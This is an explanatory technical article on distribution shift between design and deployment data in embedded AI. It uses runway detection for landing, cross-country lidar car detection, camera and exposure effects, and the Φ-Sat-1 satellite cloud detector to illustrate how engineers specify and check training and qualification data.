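# The gap between design data and deployment data in embedded AI, and how to choose training and qualification data

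## What are design data and deployment data in embedded AI?

Embedded AI is a trained model that runs on a physical product's own computer and takes input from the product's sensors. The pedestrian detector in a car is embedded AI, as is satellite software that discards cloudy pictures before sending the rest to the ground. Engineers use a learning algorithm to fit the model to examples instead of writing its behaviour rule by rule, so the product depends heavily on which examples they had.

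Design data are all the data that engineers use to train, tune and test the model before it enters service. Deployment data are the inputs the model receives in service. Each has a probability distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs, and a difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift. Under distribution shift, a model can pass every test on design data and still fail too often in the product, because the tests covered a different population of inputs.

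*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), by engineers from Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and several partners, describes in detail a system that finds the runway during landing, using a camera in the nose of the aircraft. A trained object detector first draws a box around the runway. The next stage crops the picture to that box and locates the runway's four corners. A geometric calculation then converts the corners into the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway.

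### From the first recording to service

The first step is to record the data. For the runway detector, *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides a public collection of mostly synthetic images, which come from simulation, rendering or a generative model instead of a sensor in the world. It also includes hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) provides about 110,000 images from three satellite map services and two flight simulators. It uses ten random aircraft positions in each of three distance bands for each of roughly 980 runways at 260 large airports, and renders the same positions with all five sources.

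Labelling attaches the right answer to each recording. A person marks the runway corners on a video frame, while a program can compute their positions in a rendered image if it has their exact coordinates. The public database of runway corners is usually off by a few metres, which is enough to make a label wrong, and the five generators place the same runway in slightly different spots. Bougacha and colleagues therefore had to recalculate the coordinates for each generator separately, which took a good deal of work.

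Engineers then divide the labelled images into sets. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for three independent sets in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. Engineers use the validation set, despite its name, for tuning, by comparing design choices on it. They keep the test set separate from the other two and use it to estimate performance.

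The trained model must be converted before it can run on an aircraft's computer, which has less memory and electrical power than the data-centre processors usually used for training. Engineers may store the weights with fewer digits, remove some of them, or start with a small network such as YOMO-Runwaynet, a lightweight runway detector that Bougacha and colleagues describe. EASA distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the version adapted to the target computer, and its guidance applies the test set to both. Testing the inference model matters because rounding can make it miss a runway that the trained model barely detected.

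Deployment data are the inputs a model receives in service, and they have no labels. Nobody marks the true corners of the runway on each frame during an approach, so an airline cannot directly measure the model's error rate.

Much of this path is the same for a model on a web server, but for embedded products the first problem is the sensor. A web company can train on logs from a service it already runs, whereas the camera for a new aircraft may exist only as a specification when training starts. Bougacha and colleagues had to choose an image format, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and their published example uses a 60° field of view. With those settings, a runway 45 m wide and 6,000 m away works out to fewer than seven pixels across. A slightly softer lens or some vibration in the mounting could blur most of that detail. EASA therefore suggests that developers specify brightness, contrast and vibration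 blur along with the weather.

Developers also usually freeze an embedded model at the end of development, a practice that EASA calls offline learning. Freezing ensures that the version that flies is the one that was tested, but the model then stays the same while its inputs drift. The model's errors can also change its later inputs. An error in the box makes the corners wrong, and if the autopilot steers by the resulting position, the aircraft moves and the next image shows the runway from the wrong place. No fixed collection of images reproduces this effect. EASA took a cautious approach in its 2024 issue, saying it would at first accept models from supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only where they contain no items at the two highest levels of development assurance, which apply to functions whose failure would be gravest.

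### Operating conditions, campaigns and trials

No finite dataset covers everything a camera might photograph, so engineers define the conditions under which the system should work, called the operational design domain (ODD). EASA has adapted this term from the car industry and applies it to the part of an aircraft system that contains the model. Its definition includes the range of each parameter, the distribution within that range and the dependencies between parameters. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adds that, besides the environment and the state of the aircraft, an ODD should specify whether the model has to cope with worn or failed components.

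For the runway camera, Bougacha and colleagues require the aircraft to be between 6,000 m and 280 m before the runway threshold, no more than 3° to either side of the centreline, in good weather, at a runway with the usual striped threshold markings. Far from the runway, its nose may point up to 24° away from the runway heading, compared with the 10° that Cappi and colleagues had allowed. The first LARD collection contained only single-runway airports. This made the detector's task easier but left out airports with two or more runways, which handle 80% of commercial flights according to Bougacha and colleagues.

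Designers choose the ODD, often based on what data is available. Kaakai and colleagues construct an example in which a take-off function should work from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft above it, at speeds up to Mach 0.4. There are too few take-off records from below sea level, so the designers restrict the model to sea level and above. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if an airline installs the function in one of them, it will receive inputs outside the ODD.

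A model can fail even on inputs inside its operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. Unlike a Chinese sign, a rare European sign is inside the detector's ODD, yet the detector may miss it because few training images contain it. The rare European sign is arguably the worse problem, since the system is supposed to handle it. Design data should therefore cover all the conditions in the ODD (completeness) in the prescribed proportions (representativeness).

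Qualification is the formal demonstration that a system meets its requirements for its intended use. Aviation guidance for models is still being developed, and EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August 2026. Evidence for qualification can come from an acquisition campaign, a planned effort to record and label real data, such as a month of recording approaches to chosen airports at chosen hours with a camera on a test aircraft. It can also come from a field trial, which tests the integrated camera, computer and software in their real or near-real operating environment. A campaign can run before the detector exists, whereas a field trial needs a nearly finished product. Engineers often add field trial recordings to the next round of design data.

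### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input, here an image, and y for the correct answer, here whether the image contains a runway and where. Let p stand for probabilities in the design data and q for probabilities in deployment. The expression p(y|x) means the probability of answer y given image x. The joint distribution of images and answers then splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

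*Distribution Shift*, a page in the documentation for the data-checking toolkit DataEval, distinguishes the usual types of shift by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). The mix of images changes, but the right answer for any given image stays the same. Hodge and colleagues cite a vision model that engineers train on daytime pictures and deploy at night. The correct label for a runway is still "runway", but the model has had little training on runways in the dark.

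In label shift, q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). Suppose half the design images contain a runway, and the detector finds 98% of runways and raises a false alarm on 2% of empty images. On that mix, 98% of its detections are real. If the crew switches the system on early and only one frame in ten contains a runway, the share of real detections drops to about 84%, even though runways and empty scenes look the same as before. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for the appearance of a new class of object, which is harder to handle because the model has no category for it.

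In concept shift, q(y|x) differs from p(y|x), and in the pure case the images stay the same. A change in the labelling rule is enough to cause it, and an experiment by Bougacha and colleagues gives a small example. They marked each runway as inside the ODD or in a margin just beyond it. They then scored the same detections on the same images under two rules, one that counted only the inside runways as correct answers and one that also counted those in the margin. The measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards boxes that match the true ones. A detector trained with only the inside runways as targets scored 0.70 under the narrower rule and 0.65 under the wider one. A second detector, trained with both kinds of runway as targets, scored 0.63 under the narrower rule and 0.69 under the wider one.

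Shifts in service are rarely of only one type, and DataEval warns that all three often occur together. Classifying them is still useful because the remedy depends on what has changed.

### A worked illustration: low sun

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the runway detector fails on 0.5% of images in clear light and on 8% of images when a low sun shines into the lens. The test set holds 19,000 images in clear light and 1,000 in low sun, a 95/5 mix. The detector fails on 95 of the clear images and 80 of the low-sun images, 175 out of 20,000 in all:

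0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.875%

An airline then installs the system on routes with many early-morning and evening arrivals, where 30% of the images have low sun:

0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 8% = 2.75%

The failure rate in service is about three times the 0.875% in the test report, although the detector is the same and the test contained no error. The test figure was correct for a population with 5% low sun. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states that the deployment distribution defines the population to which a performance claim applies.

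Engineers can correct the estimate without collecting new images by reweighting the test results. For each condition c, they multiply every result by q(c)/p(c), the share of that condition in service divided by its share in the test set. A clear-light image gets a weight of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and a low-sun image gets 0.30/0.05, or 6. The 95 clear-light failures then count as 70 and the 80 low-sun failures as 480, which gives a failure rate of 550 out of 20,000, or 2.75%.

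To compute these weights, engineers need the operational profile, which is a record or forecast of how often each condition occurs in use. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise because the 1,000 low-sun images now account for most of it. If all the images are independent, the standard error grows from about 0.065 to 0.26 percentage points. A condition with no test images cannot be weighted, because the weight would require dividing by p(c), which is zero.

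Bougacha and colleagues drew their aircraft positions and angles uniformly across the permitted ranges. In the farthest distance band, the aircraft may bank up to 30° either way, so about half the images show a bank of more than 15°. Airliners lined up with a runway seldom bank that steeply. Uniform sampling is a sensible way to cover the operational design domain (ODD), but an unweighted average of results on these images does not estimate the failure rate in service.

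Now suppose that the manufacturer changes the lens after the tests, and that the new lens flares more, so that the low-sun failure rate rises to 15%:

0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 15% = 4.85%

Reweighting the old test results still gives 2.75%, because it changes how much each condition counts but keeps the failure rate within each condition from the old images, which is 8% for low sun. The new lens has caused another covariate shift at the pixel level, since it changes the images but not the true position of the runway. The weights account only for the light, and the lens is not on the list of conditions. Kaakai and colleagues use the term novelties for such inputs, which fall inside the ODD as its designers described it but would have fallen outside if the description had included one more parameter. Adding the lens to the list would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the test set has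 no images from the new lens to reweight. Somebody has to record them or find a convincing way to simulate the flare.

### Why a random split hides the difference

The standard way to make a test set is to shuffle one collection of images and hold part of it back. Both parts then have the same distribution, apart from chance, so testing on the held-back part can reveal that a model has memorised its training images but cannot reveal the effect of distribution shift. If 20,000 images are held back at random from 100,000 with the illustration's 95/5 mix, about 1,000 of them will have low sun, and all 20,000 will have been taken through the old lens. The estimate will be close to 0.875% regardless of the airline's timetable. Using ten times as many images from the same source would narrow the margin of error around 0.875% but would not bring the estimate closer to 4.85%.

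Formal guarantees also apply only to data from the training distribution. EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. Hodge and colleagues use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training, test and run-time data share one distribution, and note that developers of autonomous systems often make this assumption. A random split of one dataset cannot test the assumption, because the training and test sets then come from the same distribution.

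A random split can also overstate the model's performance on the design data themselves. Bougacha and colleagues planned to use up to 150 images of each runway, 30 from each of five generators. A random half-and-half split would put about 75 of them on each side, and the detector could then score well by recognising the taxiways and fields around airports it saw in training. The problem is worse with landing videos, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Bougacha and colleagues therefore split the data by airport, using about half the airports for training and the rest for testing, so that no runway in the test set appears in training. A good score on this test is evidence that the detector works at unfamiliar airports. However, both halves come from the same five image generators and show only good weather, so the score can't be used to estimate how often the detector would fail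 in rain, at night or with the sun shining into a real lens.

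## Where does the gap come from, and how large is it?

A picture of a runway depends on the place and the weather, on the angle of the camera, and on the lens, sensor and software that turn light into pixels. A change in any of these can make deployment data differ from design data. Converting the model to run on a small computer can also change its outputs, and a model that helps steer the aircraft affects which pictures it receives next. In published experiments, the effects range from almost nothing, when only the processor changes, to more than 70 points out of 100, when a car detector trained on German data is tested on American data.

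### Place, season and users

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained the same car detector separately on each of five public driving datasets and tested each version on all five. All the datasets contain readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The KITTI dataset was recorded around Karlsruhe, by day and in clear weather, while the Waymo dataset was recorded in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View, at various hours and in varied weather. The detector draws a three-dimensional box around each car. A box counted as correct only if the volume it shared with the true box was more than 70% of the volume the two boxes covered together.

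On the easiest cars in the Waymo data, which are in full view and within 30 m, the version trained on Waymo's training data reached an average precision of 85.3 out of 100, while the version trained on KITTI reached 11.9.

The KITTI version found many of the American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 m long, and in Germany it was a 4 m Volkswagen Golf. When Wang and colleagues corrected the size of the box around each car that the KITTI version had found in the Waymo data, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. The versions trained on other datasets also drew boxes of the wrong size when tested on KITTI. They did about as well as KITTI's own version once Wang and colleagues relaxed the required overlap between predicted and true boxes to below 40%.

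A developer does not know the true size of every car, so in the same experiment Wang and colleagues also tested corrections that need less information. They resized the cars in the KITTI training scenes by the average difference in car size between the two places, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. Separately, they trained it further on ten labelled scenes from the new place.

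| Test data | KITTI version, unchanged | After resizing the training cars | After ten local scenes | Version trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| Argoverse (Miami, Pittsburgh) | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes (Boston, Singapore) | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |

Larger cars change the lidar readings, which is covariate shift. There is probably also some concept shift. Lidar measures only the side of a car that faces it, so the detector estimates the hidden length based on its training data, and the same readings from a rear bumper correspond to a longer vehicle in Phoenix than in Karlsruhe. This would explain why ten labelled scenes help so much, since their labels give the cars' true lengths, which the lidar readings lack.

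The datasets differed in lidar as well as geography. The nuScenes cars carried a single 32-beam unit, which produces sparse readings. For boxes drawn on a flat map instead of in three dimensions, the version trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 on nuScenes data and 89.0 on a dataset from Palo Alto with better lidar. Deployment data can therefore be easier than design data.

Season and users mostly change how often each condition occurs, as in the earlier example of the airline with many low-sun arrivals. Hodge and colleagues also mention rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated. Both kinds of change are covariate shift, while a crew's habit of switching the runway detector on early causes label shift.

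### Viewpoint and mounting

Small changes in how a camera is mounted can have a large effect. If a mechanic fits the runway camera, which has a 60° field of view and 1,024 pixels, one degree off, the runway moves by about 15 pixels near the centre of the image. That is more than twice the runway's width in the image at 6,000 m. For the model that finds the corners, this is covariate shift, because the correct answer is still where the corners appear in the image. For the complete system, it is concept shift, because the same image now corresponds to a different aircraft attitude. The geometric calculation will be wrong by one degree even if the model finds every corner perfectly.

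*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes a larger change of viewpoint. It reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, about an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said that the program "actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

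Confidence here is the score a model gives its own answer. If the scores are well calibrated, answers scored at 90% are right nine times out of ten. In Simpson's account only about one in four was right, so discarding low-confidence detections would probably have let most of the errors through. This is arguably worse than the low accuracy itself, as Simpson also thought.

The case rests on one general's spoken remarks, and the Defense One article cites no test report, gives no number of images and does not define accuracy. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* repeats the Defense One account. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* retells the same remarks but changes the missile to a surface-to-air one. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the published account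 doesn't show how much of the failure came from the angle. The 25% figure is best treated as an anecdote about overconfidence.

Defense One gives a good reason why such gaps persist in weapon systems. An air force may have many overhead images but very few from other angles, because the other angles were of no use on the battlefield. A car company that lacks pictures of pedestrians from the side can take them, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to get.

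### Lens, sensor and image processing

Two cameras photographing the same object from the same position still produce different data. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) put five phones on a mount in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, which the phones photographed from five angles. One MobileNetV2 model, a small image classifier designed for phones, then labelled every photo.

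Accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%. Yet for 14–17% of the pictures, the model labeled at least one phone's photo correctly and another's incorrectly. Cidon and colleagues call this percentage instability. It can be high even when accuracies match. If the model is right on 60% of the photos from each of two phones, the percentage of pictures it gets right on only one phone can be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

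Cidon and colleagues then varied one stage at a time. They saved raw photos as JPEGs at three quality levels. Average accuracy changed by only half a percentage point, but 7.6% of the photos were classified correctly at one quality level and incorrectly at another. When they saved the photos in four different file formats, the figure was 9.66%. The image signal processor, the part of a camera that corrects colour and removes noise, had the largest effect. Phones do not give access to this processor, so the researchers used two desktop photo programs instead, and 14.11% of the photos were classified correctly with one program and incorrectly with the other.

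A camera supplier can create covariate shift in an embedded product with a software update, even if the lens and the model stay the same. Average accuracy on a test set may barely change, so to detect the shift, engineers can capture the same scenes with the old and new camera software and compare the model's predictions image by image.

Exposure can do much more damage. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures from a standard collection on a screen in a dark room. They photographed each one with the ceiling lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and dozens of manual settings for sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting 202,000 photos make up the ImageNet-ES dataset.

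ResNet-50, an older classifier often used as a baseline, was right on 86.3% of the original pictures but only 32.2% of the automatic-exposure photos. At the best manual setting, which Baek and colleagues chose after seeing the results, it was right on 80.1%. Photographing a screen therefore lowered accuracy by only about six points, and automatic exposure accounts for the rest of the drop. Camera makers tune automatic exposure to please people, but some of the photos on which the model did best look washed out to a human viewer. Turning the lamps on or off under automatic exposure changed ResNet-50's accuracy by just 4.4 points.

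Training on pictures distorted by two strong digital methods raised accuracy on a benchmark of digital blur, noise and similar defects from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on the real photos fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a comparison without those methods, replacing half the training pictures with real photos from the same studio raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%. A developer who uses a digital benchmark to judge robustness to a real camera could easily choose the wrong model.

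Baek and colleagues acknowledge that real objects interact with light differently from a glowing screen in a dark room. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a follow-up dataset of 192,000 photos of subjects that give off no light, taken under six kinds of lighting. The subjects were printed pictures, as *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains, so they were more realistic than a screen but still flat.

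### Φ-Sat-1: training for a camera with no pictures

Φ-Sat-1 is a European Space Agency (ESA) experiment that put a neural network on a small satellite to sort pictures before transmission. It launched on 3 September 2020, according to ESA's *Phi sats programme*. Its camera, HyperScout-2, records light in many narrow colour bands, which makes each picture large. The network, CloudScout, labels each picture cloudy or not cloudy, and the satellite discards the cloudy ones to save its limited radio capacity.

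The developers had to train the network before HyperScout-2 had taken any pictures in orbit. ESA's *Bringing Convolutional Neural Networks to the edge* describes how they took labelled images from Sentinel-2, an Earth-observation mission already in service, and altered the resolution, colour bands and noise to imitate the new camera. The design data were therefore partly synthetic, although they began as real measurements.

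*CloudScout*, the paper that introduced the network, lists the mission's requirements. The network could take up at most 5 MB, so that the ground team could upload a new version over a slow link. It had to be at least 85% accurate, even on difficult scenes such as clouds over ice. At most 1.2% of its answers could be false positives (clear pictures wrongly labelled cloudy), because the satellite would discard those pictures. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) reports that the network is 92% accurate on Sentinel-2 data.

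In *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection*, Du, Doan and colleagues (2023) rebuilt CloudScout's design, trained it on Sentinel-2 images, and tested how it coped with a change of instrument by using images from Landsat 9, an American satellite with similar colour bands. With three bands as input, as on Φ-Sat-1, accuracy fell from 92.07% on Sentinel-2 to 66.40% on Landsat 9, well below the mission's minimum. False positives were only 0.80% of the answers, so nearly all the errors were missed clouds. A satellite with this fault would waste radio capacity on cloudy images but discard few clear ones.

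With eight bands the result was worse, and accuracy fell from 92.41% to 52.00%. The errors were also of the opposite kind, since the remaining 48.00% were all false positives, meaning clear pictures that the satellite would have discarded. The extra bands had given the network more ways to depend on the particular instrument.

A change of satellite does not always reduce performance this much. *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (2025) cites a small network that was trained on ordinary colour images from Sentinel-2 and reached about 90% accuracy on images from another satellite, FACSAT-1. Data from an older instrument can also help once a few images from the new one exist. *Transfer Learning for Onboard Cloud Segmentation in Thermal Earth Observation* (2025) describes a cloud detector for the FOREST-2 satellite and measures it by F1 score,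 which combines missed clouds and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The detector scored 0.850 when trained on FOREST-2 images alone and 0.877 when the developers added images from Landsat 7.

Φ-Sat-1 is much better documented than the Air Force case. The requirements, the network design and the origin of the training data are public, and Via Satellite (2020) reported within weeks of launch that HyperScout-2 had delivered an image processed by AI in space. The detector's accuracy in orbit is less clear. The abstract of *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) calls AI a "reliable and accurate tool" for the job but gives no error rate. ESA reports 86% accuracy with 15% false positives, but for networks that one of its laboratories built to learn about the technology. The fall to 66.40% isn't an in-orbit result either, since Du and colleagues used Landsat 9 in place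 of the new camera. They also didn't adjust their training images to imitate the new camera's properties, whereas the Φ-Sat-1 developers had done so for HyperScout-2. The fall shows how large the risk was, but the developers' adjustments may have removed much of it.

### Ageing and dirt

A camera also changes after it enters service. Hodge and colleagues list cameras that start producing blurred images and mountings that degrade and let in more vibration. Du and colleagues add sensor drift, and note that two copies of the same sensor can differ even when new. All of these produce covariate shift as long as the object remains visible. If dirt hides the runway completely, the correct answer for the same image can also change. A uniformly grey image contained no runway in the design data, but in service there may be one behind the dirt.

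Unlike the other causes, ageing changes the data gradually. A new lens or a new country changes it on the first day, when engineers are still watching closely, but dirt and wear accumulate over months and affect each aircraft in a fleet differently. Test data from a new, clean camera can therefore be representative at first and become less so over time, without any event that would prompt engineers to test again.

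### Numerical conversion

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, changes the model but not the pictures or the right answers, so it causes no distribution shift. However, test results for the trained model may not hold for the quantised version in the product.

The measured effects of conversion are small. Du and colleagues converted their cloud detectors from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers to run on a board with the same type of chip as Φ-Sat-1, and found a negligible effect on performance. Cidon and colleagues ran a model on the same stored images on five phones with different processors. The model was right on some phones and wrong on others for 0.64% of the images, which the researchers traced to how the phones' software opened JPEG files. The difference disappeared with PNG files, which store every pixel exactly.

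These results may not hold for harsher conversions. A 16-bit number keeps about three significant decimal digits, whereas an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values to cover the whole range of a weight. Conversion is also likely to have a larger effect on distant runways, which the model barely detects. EASA's objectives LM-06 and IMP-04 concern model conversion. Running the same test images through the trained and converted models takes little extra work because the labels already exist.

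### Feedback

An autopilot that steers by the detector's output can enlarge the detector's errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose the runway detector is wrong by 2 m sideways when the aircraft is on the centreline, and that its error grows by half a metre for each metre the aircraft is off to the side. The autopilot steers until the detector reports zero offset. If the true offset is e, this happens when

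e = 2 + 0.5e

which gives e = 4 m. A test on pictures from the centreline would have found an error of 2 m, and the aircraft settles twice as far out. If the error grew by 0.9 m per metre, the aircraft would settle 20 m from the centreline. At 1 m per metre or more it would never settle. This is covariate shift that the model causes itself, and its size depends on how the error changes with position, which a test at a single position cannot reveal.

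Feedback can also affect which data engineers receive. Φ-Sat-1 was designed to discard pictures that its network labelled cloudy, so a clear picture mislabelled as cloudy would never reach the ground. Engineers who collected new training data only from the pictures that arrived could correct missed clouds but not false positives. The eight-band detector's errors on Landsat 9 were all false positives, so if a satellite used that detector to discard pictures, the ones reaching the ground would show no sign of a fault.

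### Do larger pretrained models close the gap?

Many developers now start from a large vision model that others have trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more. Those pictures come from many cameras and many kinds of light, so one would expect the model to lose less accuracy when these change. Baek and colleagues tested this on their automatic-exposure photos. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned pictures, DINOv2 on 142 million selected pictures, and the other models in the table on the standard ImageNet collection.

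| Model | Parameters | Original pictures (% right) | Automatic exposure (% right) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3 | 32.2 | 54.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1 | 51.4 | 36.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0 | 60.1 | 31.9 |
| DINOv2-b | 90 million | 93.6 | 74.5 | 19.1 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7 | 79.1 | 15.6 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7 | 84.3 | 10.4 |

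The large pretrained models lose much less, though still at least ten points. Size alone does not explain the improvement. SwinV2-B loses 31.9 points and DINOv2-b loses 19.1, though they are about the same size, which suggests that the breadth and method of pretraining matter a lot. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest model in the table, loses less than ResNet-50, which has five times as many parameters. These models are several years old, and newer ones may lose less.

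Whether such a model fits on board depends on the product. At 16 bits per parameter, DINOv2-g needs about 2.2 GB for its weights, more than 400 times the 5 MB limit on Φ-Sat-1. Even the ordinary ResNet50 that Du and colleagues tried was too big, at 94 MB, although it lost far less performance than CloudScout when moved to Landsat 9, falling only from 93.10% to 90.80%. Du and colleagues showed that engineers could adapt it to a new camera by uploading just 1% of its weights. That would help where radio capacity is limited, but the satellite would still have to store and run the whole network.

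*IA embarquée*, by Coggiola, Bruno and colleagues, compares networks of 10 to 36 million parameters on the ground with one of 200,000 on the satellite for CO3D, a French Earth-observation mission. The F1 score for finding ships is 89% on the ground and 82% on board, and for aircraft it is 94% and 90%. The paper lists electricity, heat and radiation among the obstacles to running more on board. A car or an airliner has more power to spare than a small satellite, so power will limit the model less, but the model still has to process each frame before the next decision is due.

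A developer who controls the camera can adjust its exposure instead of using a larger model. At the best manual exposure, EfficientNet-B0 classified 83.8% of the photos correctly, compared with 79.1% under automatic exposure for OpenCLIP-h, which has about 120 times as many parameters. The best setting varied with the lighting, so a product would need a way to choose it during operation without knowing the correct labels. Baek and colleagues do not solve this problem.

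## How do you specify and check what the data must represent?

Engineers can plan for a low sun or a different lens only if the data requirements mention it. A data requirement expresses a condition in the operational design domain (ODD) as something engineers can count, such as "30% of the test images have a low sun ahead of the aircraft". It must state a parameter that describes the condition, the range of allowed values, a target distribution (the share of images for each part of the range) and a source for that target.

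### A data requirement for the runway camera

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to define the parameters of the ODD (objective DA-03) and then the data quality requirements (DA-04), including completeness, representativeness and label accuracy. Experts should review the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them (DA-07). The paper does not explain how to choose a target distribution.

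Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose an order of preference for the source of each parameter's target distribution in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). Engineers first look for real-world data, then for data from a representative simulation. If they find neither, they ask whether physics suggests a distribution, and only then turn to expert judgement or an existing standard. They flag any parameter that still has no source and investigate it further. They record the source of every target and the reason for choosing it.

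For the runway camera, this procedure might produce the table below. The ranges for distance, angle and bank come from Bougacha and colleagues, and the other entries are invented.

| Parameter | Range | Target distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | 6,000 m to 280 m | Uniform | Physics: constant speed and a fixed frame rate |
| Angle from centreline | 3° either way | Bell-shaped around 0° | Flight recorders on the current fleet |
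| Bank | 30° either way | Narrow bell around 0° | Flight recorders on the current fleet |
| Sun | Behind, to the side, high ahead, low ahead | 30% low ahead | Timetable and solar tables |
| Visibility | 5 km and above | Mostly clear air | Weather records at the destinations |
| Runway width | 30 m to 60 m | Share of landings on each runway | Timetable |
| Vibration blur | 0 to 3 pixels | Mostly under 1 pixel | Simulation of the aircraft's nose |
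| Dirt on the lens | Clean to heavily spotted | 80% clean | Judgement of maintenance engineers |

The source column shows which rows to revise when something changes. If the airline adds evening flights, the sun row is out of date, but the distance row still holds. The dirt row has the weakest source, and a few months of lens inspections would give a better one.

The target can differ from the operational profile. A developer may want half of the training images to have a low sun because the detector finds them difficult, even though the sun is low in only 30% of landings. The training and test sets can have separate targets, and engineers can later reweight the test results to match the operational profile. EASA's definition of representativeness allows this because it requires data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" but lets the developer decide which distribution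 is right.

### Completeness without representativeness, and the reverse

A test set with a quarter of its images in each of the four sun positions is complete for that parameter, but it is not representative if the sun is behind the aircraft on most landings.

Conversely, a random sample has the right proportions, apart from chance variation, but can easily miss rare conditions. If engineers draw 20,000 images at random from service, and the ODD includes a condition that occurs in one image in 50,000, there is a 67% probability that the sample contains no example of it.

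Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness, arguing that adding data to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier completeness check. This order seems backwards, because a combination of conditions that the data already covers stays covered when images are added. Adding images to fill missing combinations does change the proportions, so engineers need to check representativeness again at the end. A simpler solution may be to keep two test sets, one built to cover the ODD and one sampled to match the operational profile.

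### Pairs and combinations of conditions

Some failures occur only when two conditions are present together. A low sun may be harmless in clear air but blinding in haze, so a test set with plenty of low sun and plenty of haze can still miss the problem if no image has both.

Suppose engineers divide each of the eight parameters in the table into four levels. That gives 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, more than three for every image in a 20,000-image test set. Covering pairs of values is far easier. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels:

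28 × 16 = 448

Each image covers 28 of these, one for each pair of parameters. A standard experimental design called the L32 array covers all 448 with 32 images.

EASA asks developers to cover all pairs of ODD parameters when they evaluate the trained model (LM-16) and again when they evaluate the finished component that contains it (IMP-12). This is a modest demand, since 32 images can include at most half of the 3,584 combinations of three values. One image per pair also gives very little information about how often the detector fails. If the detector succeeds on that image, its failure rate for the pair could still be as high as 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

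A stricter standard is to cover every combination that matters. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues tried this in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), using VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the relative altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. That makes about 6.1 million combinations, or 192,000 with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed at zero, as in their simulations.

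Many of the combinations cannot lead to a collision. When the aircraft are a minute apart, a large difference in altitude can still shrink to nothing, but a few seconds before closest approach only a small difference is dangerous. The study removes a combination only if it is provably impossible or uncritical, and reports that the method reduces the space by roughly 60%. Coverage is then

r = (required combinations with at least one data point) / (all required combinations)

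and the dataset passes only if r = 1. Otherwise, engineers get a list of the missing combinations, which they can simulate next. A runway camera needs real images as well, and collecting a missing combination may take a flight at a particular hour.

The study also warns that covering a combination does not guarantee correct behaviour there. A test can reach the right part of the ODD and still miss a fault.

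### Three measures of mismatch

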